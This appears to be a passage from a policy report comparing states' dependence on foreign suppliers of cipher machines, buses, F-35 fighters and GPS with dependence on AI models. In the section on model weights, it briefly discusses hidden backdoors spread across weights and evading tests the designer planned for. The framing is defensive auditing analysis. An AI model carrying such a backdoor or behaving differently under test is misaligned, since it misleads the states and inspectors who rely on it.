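The machines encrypted messages, but American and German experts had weakened the encryption method so that they could break it much faster than anyone else. They wanted the weakened method to pass the usual statistical tests, and the weakness to look like a human mistake if anyone found it. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for most other customers.

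Several buyers became suspicious, usually because of how the United States or its allies behaved:

- The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western connections and never bought its machines.
- Argentina suspected the machines after the Falklands War of 1982. The company sent an expert, who was in on the secret, to blame an older speech scrambler and call the main cipher machine unbreakable. Argentina kept buying.
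- Iran grew concerned after President Reagan revealed in 1986 that the United States had read Libyan messages. In 1992, it arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the operation, and Iran resumed buying soon after his release.

Press reports in the 1990s led several other customers to suspend or cancel their contracts. No published account describes a customer proving the rigging by testing its own machines. Some of the company's engineers came closer, including Peter Frutiger, who apparently fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines in the 1970s without permission. The company fired him after the Americans noticed that they could no longer read Syrian messages.

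Syria got secure machines because someone who understood the design repaired them. Argentina had good reason to be suspicious but relied on the supplier's own expert to investigate.

### The buses in the mountain

In 2025, the Oslo public transport operator Ruter tested two electric buses to find out what their manufacturers could access remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter drove both into a disused mine, where rock blocked outside signals.

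Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese bus could receive software updates remotely, while the Dutch bus could not. The connection ran through a Romanian SIM card, which also gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. The manufacturer, Yutong, could therefore in theory stop the bus. Ruter did not report any actual shutdown, and Yutong called remote intervention technically impossible, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

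Ruter responded with new firewalls and stricter requirements for future purchases (Fortune, 2025). According to Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026), by June 2026 it could monitor and delay signals before they reached the buses. The same page corrects Ruter's 2025 statement that the cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet. Ruter now says that the cameras do send images over the internet, through a system fitted later, but only to the companies that run the buses. Ruter had trouble describing all the buses' connections even though it had taken its buses into a mine.

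In *ITS Norway mener*, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write that nobody had shown that removing the SIM card would solve the problem, although some commentators had concluded that it would. Tjomsland worked on the test project. A bus can also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a manufacturer could hide a second, electronic SIM on a chip. They add that the manufacturer encrypts the updates and controls the process, so outsiders can't freely inspect them. Even if Ruter can't read an update, delaying it helps, because Ruter can test it on one bus before the rest of the fleet receives it.

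Other buyers checked less. The Danish operator Movia had the accounting firm EY review its buses. EY relied on questionnaires and documents, did not test a bus, and found no documented reason to consider Chinese buses riskier. Movia has since said it will tighten its security (Hemmer-Hansen 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*). Singapore's transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it their buses could not receive remote commands, though it was also having independent experts test them.

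Norway already depends heavily on these buses. Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were made in China and that Oslo had ordered 76 more. Without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries outside its security partnerships by 2033, according to Mari Gisvold Solberg's *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* (2026). The government has proposed guidance for buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security requires it (Tu.no, *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet*, 2026), but as of November it had not banned Chinese buses. Movia estimated that choosing European buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

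### Which lessons apply to model weights

Huawei's incomplete deliveries show why auditors of an AI service should establish, before testing it, that the supplier has given them every part, including the filters, routing rules and system prompt. Rerunning a sample of real requests, as in a secure-room audit, could reveal a missing part.

Binary equivalence is partly easier to check for AI. Weights don't have to be compiled before they run, so a state with its own copy only has to compare hashes, which is simpler than anything Huawei's inspectors could do. But a model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it, and a dependent state can't afford to repeat the training run to confirm that they produced the weights.

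The software around the model is ordinary code, so inspectors can examine it as they did in Banbury. They may now be able to work much faster, because AI models have become good at finding software flaws. A state would probably need a foreign model for this too, so it should use one from a different supplier.

The comparison fails for model weights. When inspectors in Banbury found a line of code that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one, they could explain what it did, ask Huawei to change it and check the correction. A backdoor in a model may be spread across millions of weights, so even if a scanner finds the trigger, there is no line to delete. Inspectors therefore have to rely much more on testing what the model does, and ordinary tests may reveal little when the designer has planned for them, as the experience of Crypto AG's customers shows.

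Inspectors of AI models also have less time. The NCSC wanted the Huawei centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. An AI supplier may replace its leading model several times in that period.

Crypto AG made different versions of its cipher machines for different customers, so states that run the same AI model have good reason to compare the hashes of their copies. However, the model can still behave differently for two countries even if their copies are identical.

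Ruter's test in the mine resembles the disconnection test for locally run models. But a bus can still carry passengers without a connection to its manufacturer, while a model that runs only on the supplier's computers cannot be used once the connection is cut.

A state that downloads an open-weight model can also keep using the version it inspected while it decides whether to trust the next one. Britain could not do this with Huawei's equipment, which would have become unsafe without updates, so it had to keep accepting them from a company it did not fully trust.

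## Supply guarantees for weapons and satellite navigation

Air forces that fly American fighters worry that the jets' updates might stop, whereas Britain worried about what Huawei's next update might contain. For decades, weapons buyers have tried to secure their supplies through promises, priority agreements, stockpiles and local factories.

### What Britain was promised about the F-35

The F-35 Joint Strike Fighter is a stealth aircraft built by the American company Lockheed Martin. Eight countries helped the United States pay for its development, and Britain was the only top-tier partner among them. British ministers wanted the aircraft's source code because without it Britain would need American help to add a weapon or change the software.

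In March 2006, the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told Congress that Britain would not sign up for the next phase of the F-35 programme without the technology it needed to operate and sustain its aircraft. Australia made the same threat, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. That May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair said Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the F-35 and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it, though FlightGlobal reported that officials were still working out the details. Later that year, a parliamentary committee urged the defence ministry to put most of its effort and money into a "Plan B" aircraft if the assurances did not arrive by the end of December. Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme. Drayson signed on 12 December, saying he had the necessary assurances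 (*Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal*, 2006).

In November 2009, the F-35 programme's head of international affairs told Reuters that the United States would not give the aircraft's source code to any partner (Defense Industry Daily, *F-35 JSF Program*). An American facility would develop the software and distribute upgrades. The British defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of getting the rest (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010, *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*).

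It is hard to say whether this broke the 2006 promise, because Bush and Blair's statement promised Britain certain abilities but did not mention source code. *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011) collected the views of 16 British officials and industry representatives. Some said Britain had received what it needed so far, but one official remained unconvinced, even though some of the agreements were in writing. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the parliamentary committee, feared that Britain could not fit the European Meteor missile to the aircraft without the code. In 2025, British F-35s still could not fire Meteor, partly because of delays to the wider upgrade programme.

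The defence writer Bill Sweetman believes that Washington refused in 2009 because it judged that its partners were already committed. If he is right, Britain's best chance to settle the details was before Drayson signed.

### What the F-35 needs from the United States

Before a flight, the crew load a mission data file, which contains models of enemy radars and other transmitters. The aircraft identifies threats by comparing the signals it picks up with these models. The planning system also uses the models to plot the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect the aircraft. If the enemy changes its radars and nobody updates the file, the aircraft still flies, but it may misidentify a threat or follow a route that is no longer safe.

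An American unit, the F-35 Partner Support Complex, programs and tests these files for 11 countries, which fund it entirely. American policy forbids those countries to run independent tests outside the continental United States, according to an official page quoted in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

The files reach the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, or its successor ODIN, which also manages maintenance and spare parts. Many of the aircraft's electronic units are sealed, so owners have to send them to approved facilities for repair.

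Israel is the only operator with a deal to fly its F-35s outside this network, install its own software and do the heaviest maintenance itself. It still needs spare parts from abroad and is one of the 11 countries that the American unit serves.

Turkey, by contrast, lost its place in the programme in 2019, mainly because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles. It never received the F-35s it had paid for. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million replacing them as suppliers. Turkey's role in production made its expulsion more expensive but did not prevent it.

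### The "kill switch" debate

In March 2025, after the United States suspended support for Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could remotely disable an ally's F-35s. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block its aircraft from outside. On 18 March, the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch" (Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*). By then, two allies had publicly begun to reconsider which fighters to buy (Breaking Defense, 2025).

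There is no evidence of a switch, though a buyer without the source code can't rule one out. TWZ argues that the United States doesn't need a switch. If it stopped supporting the aircraft, the mission data would go out of date, failed electronic units would stay broken, and the owner would have to strip some aircraft for parts to keep others flying. The Swiss ministry conceded that full independence would mean developing the whole system at home, which it considered unrealistic.

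Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but thinks critics focus too much on the F-35. If the United States cut off support, a country that also relies on it for targeting, satellite communications and munitions would have worse problems than out-of-date mission data.

### The pause in support for Ukraine

The United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine on 3 March 2025, three days after an angry meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelensky. It lifted the suspension on 11 March (CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*), when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire.

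The loss of intelligence immediately affected Ukrainian strikes. One Ukrainian officer told reporters that his side had stopped receiving coordinates for strikes with HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. He expected Russia to respond by moving its supplies closer to the front. Another officer, in Russia's Kursk region, received his last American coordinates for a long-range drone strike on 3 March, according to the Daily Herald.

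Assessments differ on how much the halt in equipment harmed Ukraine. The political scientist Mikhail Alexseev predicted in Al Jazeera's *How will US pause on intelligence sharing affect Ukraine?* that it would have no significant effect on the battlefield for at least two months. But the US military's European Command later said that the delay in munitions had harmed Ukraine's operations, weakened its position in peace talks, and had lasting effects on deliveries of artillery shells and fuzes, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), the American watchdog for this aid. The command had better information than an outside academic, though the published account does not include its method for measuring the harm.

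The pause also reportedly affected the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16 fighters. An American squadron had reprogrammed these jammers before European countries delivered the aircraft. American forces don't use the system, so it was new to the squadron, which worked it out in two weeks with Danish and Norwegian data (Aronson, in *Dominate the spectrum*). On 9 March, RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025) relayed a Forbes report that American support for the jammers had stopped. A Forbes passage in Zona Militar explains that Russia could switch its radars to slightly different frequencies, leaving Ukraine with jammers set to the old ones. The pause lasted eight days, which was too short to show how quickly the lack of updates would matter.

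Much of the support was donated, so the United States could withhold it without breaking a sales contract. A paying customer would have a stronger legal claim, but its jammers would go out of date just as fast if the support stopped.

The Pentagon paused some deliveries again on 1 July 2025, this time because it was worried about its own stocks, and resumed them about a week later. The Polish think tank OSW considers internal Pentagon processes a more likely cause than political pressure, and notes that European countries can't replace some of the American weapons. Within four months, Ukraine therefore faced both the risk that the United States would withhold supplies to influence it and the risk that the United States would keep them for its own forces.

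### Security-of-supply arrangements

Defence ministries address the second risk with a standard agreement called a security-of-supply arrangement. In an arrangement with the United States, each side agrees to help the other get its defence orders filled quickly. By August 2024, the Pentagon had signed such arrangements with 18 countries.

Suppose Norway urgently needs a part from an American factory that has a long waiting list. Its defence ministry asks the Pentagon to support a priority rating for the order. If the Pentagon agrees that the order serves American national defence, and the Commerce Department authorises the rating, the factory must fill the order before unrated ones. In return, Norwegian companies voluntarily promise to give American orders priority.

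American law obliges the factory to respect a rating, but the arrangements are not legally binding and do not oblige the US government to grant one. American officials used ratings to speed up some orders from allies who were fighting alongside American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. This is weak evidence of what they would do for an ally whose war or policy they opposed.

A country's place in the queue can also change after it has ordered and paid. In July 2025, the United States told Switzerland that the five Patriot air-defence systems it had ordered in 2022 would arrive late because Ukraine's needs came first. Switzerland had no security-of-supply arrangement with the Pentagon, but even with one, Washington would still have decided the priorities.

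Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden signed a treaty in 2000 in which they agreed not to hinder defence supplies to one another and to consult in an emergency. The treaty is harder to abandon than a non-binding arrangement, but it covers only what the six countries make.

A priority rating does not replace an export licence, so it helps during a shortage but not when the producer state refuses to supply. An AI agreement modelled on these arrangements could give a hospital in Oslo priority when computing power was scarce, but it would not have restored Anthropic's withdrawn models in June 2026.

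### Stockpiles, local repair and licensed production

A buyer can inspect a stockpile. One industry representative told Moore and colleagues that when Switzerland bought the HAWK system, it also bought 25 years' worth of supplies and spares because it did not want to depend on American policy staying the same.

Local repair can make a stockpile last much longer. Suppose an air force has 50 aircraft that each fly 200 hours a year, and a certain part fails once every 500 flying hours. The fleet flies 10,000 hours a year and needs 20 replacements, so 40 spares last two years. If a local workshop can repair 70% of the failed parts, the air force uses only six spares a year, and the same 40 last almost seven years. The defence ministry can count the spares and watch the workshop repair a broken part.

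A state also has to check who owns the spare parts. F-35 operators share a pool of parts that the United States owns until they are installed in an aircraft. A large stock of parts at a Norwegian air base may therefore be a weaker guarantee of supply than it appears.

Under licensed production, a local company makes the weapon with the foreign designer's permission. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes Patriot interceptors in Japan this way, but in 2024 a shortage of American-made seekers, which guide the missile to its target, kept it from increasing its output of about 30 a year. A buyer should therefore trace the imported parts, especially those with only one maker.

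Replacing a foreign supplier can also require the producer state's permission. Moore and colleagues quote a British company that had a fire at one of its suppliers and decided it was better to wait for the supplier to rebuild than to seek American approval for a new one.

Starting production at home can work for simpler goods. In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns. The German company Rheinmetall set up its own production line and delivered the first rounds in September 2023, which was fast for the arms industry, but Ukraine had needed the ammunition in 2022.

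### GPS and Galileo

The United States developed GPS, the satellite navigation system, for its armed forces. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even after the country stopped reducing the signal's accuracy, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

The European Commission proposed a separate European system, Galileo, in 1999, and EU governments approved money for its development in March 2002. By then, the civilian GPS signal had been accurate for almost two years, but that had not reassured Europe enough to drop the project. The Pentagon had lobbied against Galileo, partly because it feared interference with a new American military signal. In 2004, the US and the EU agreed to separate their signals so that American forces could jam Galileo's civilian signal in a war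 zone without blocking their own.

Galileo's first services began in December 2016, 17 years after the Commission proposed the system. The EU budgeted about €3.4 billion for satellite navigation for 2007 to 2013, €7 billion for 2014 to 2020 and €9 billion for 2021 to 2027. These sums include EGNOS, a smaller system that improves the accuracy of GPS over Europe.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, because assurances are never fully credible. This explanation is probably too simple for Europe, which also wanted contracts for its space industry and a navigation system under civilian control. Still, European governments spent billions on a substitute even though they were allies of the United States and had received GPS free of charge for years.

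Galileo created a similar problem for Britain, which had helped pay for it. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU excluded it from work on the system's secure government signal. In 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May said that British forces would not use Galileo. Her government studied building a British system, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but the next government dropped the plan in 2020. States that build a joint AI model should agree at the start on what a departing member may keep.

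### How AI models compare

A closed AI service is more like GPS or shared intelligence than a fighter aircraft, because the customer has nothing left when the supplier stops providing it. A downloaded open-weight model is more like an aircraft with a complete set of spares.

| | F-35 | GPS | Closed AI service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If support stops | Loses effectiveness as enemies change their radars and parts fail | Stops at once | Stops at once | Keeps working but falls behind newer models |
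| Alternatives | No close equivalent for most buyers | Three other global systems | Several companies, mostly under two governments | Many models, with the best mostly from China |
| What the buyer can stockpile | Spare parts, within limits | Nothing | Nothing | The whole model |
| Buyer's bargaining power | Greatest before it commits | Very little, since the service is free | Depends on how easily it can leave | Not needed for a stored version |

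An air force that loses support for its F-35s may have weeks or months to negotiate while the aircraft remain useful, but users of a closed AI service may have only hours if they lose access. A stored model, like a jammer, becomes less useful as it falls behind the adversary's technology.

Bronk estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35, but a ministry could test another AI model and move to it within weeks. Satellite navigation shows the value of suppliers under different governments. Many phones use American, European, Russian and Chinese satellites at the same time, so they lose little if one system fails.

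A state can stockpile open-weight models by copying the weights, whereas an arms buyer cannot copy its spare parts. If the model is a closed service, the state has nothing to store unless the supplier agrees to deposit a copy of the model.

**Bargaining power.** The F-35's partners helped pay for its development and made many of its parts, but they were small customers compared with the United States. Britain planned to buy up to 150 aircraft, according to The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*, while the Pentagon aims to buy 2,470 (GAO, 2025). Some dependent states make things the AI industry needs, such as South Korea's memory chips and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines. These are much harder to replace than Turkey's aircraft parts were, so threatening to withhold them would be a stronger threat. Most states have nothing comparable, but an AI contract may last only a year or two, whereas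 an air force keeps a fighter for decades. A ministry with another model ready can therefore threaten to leave at each renewal.
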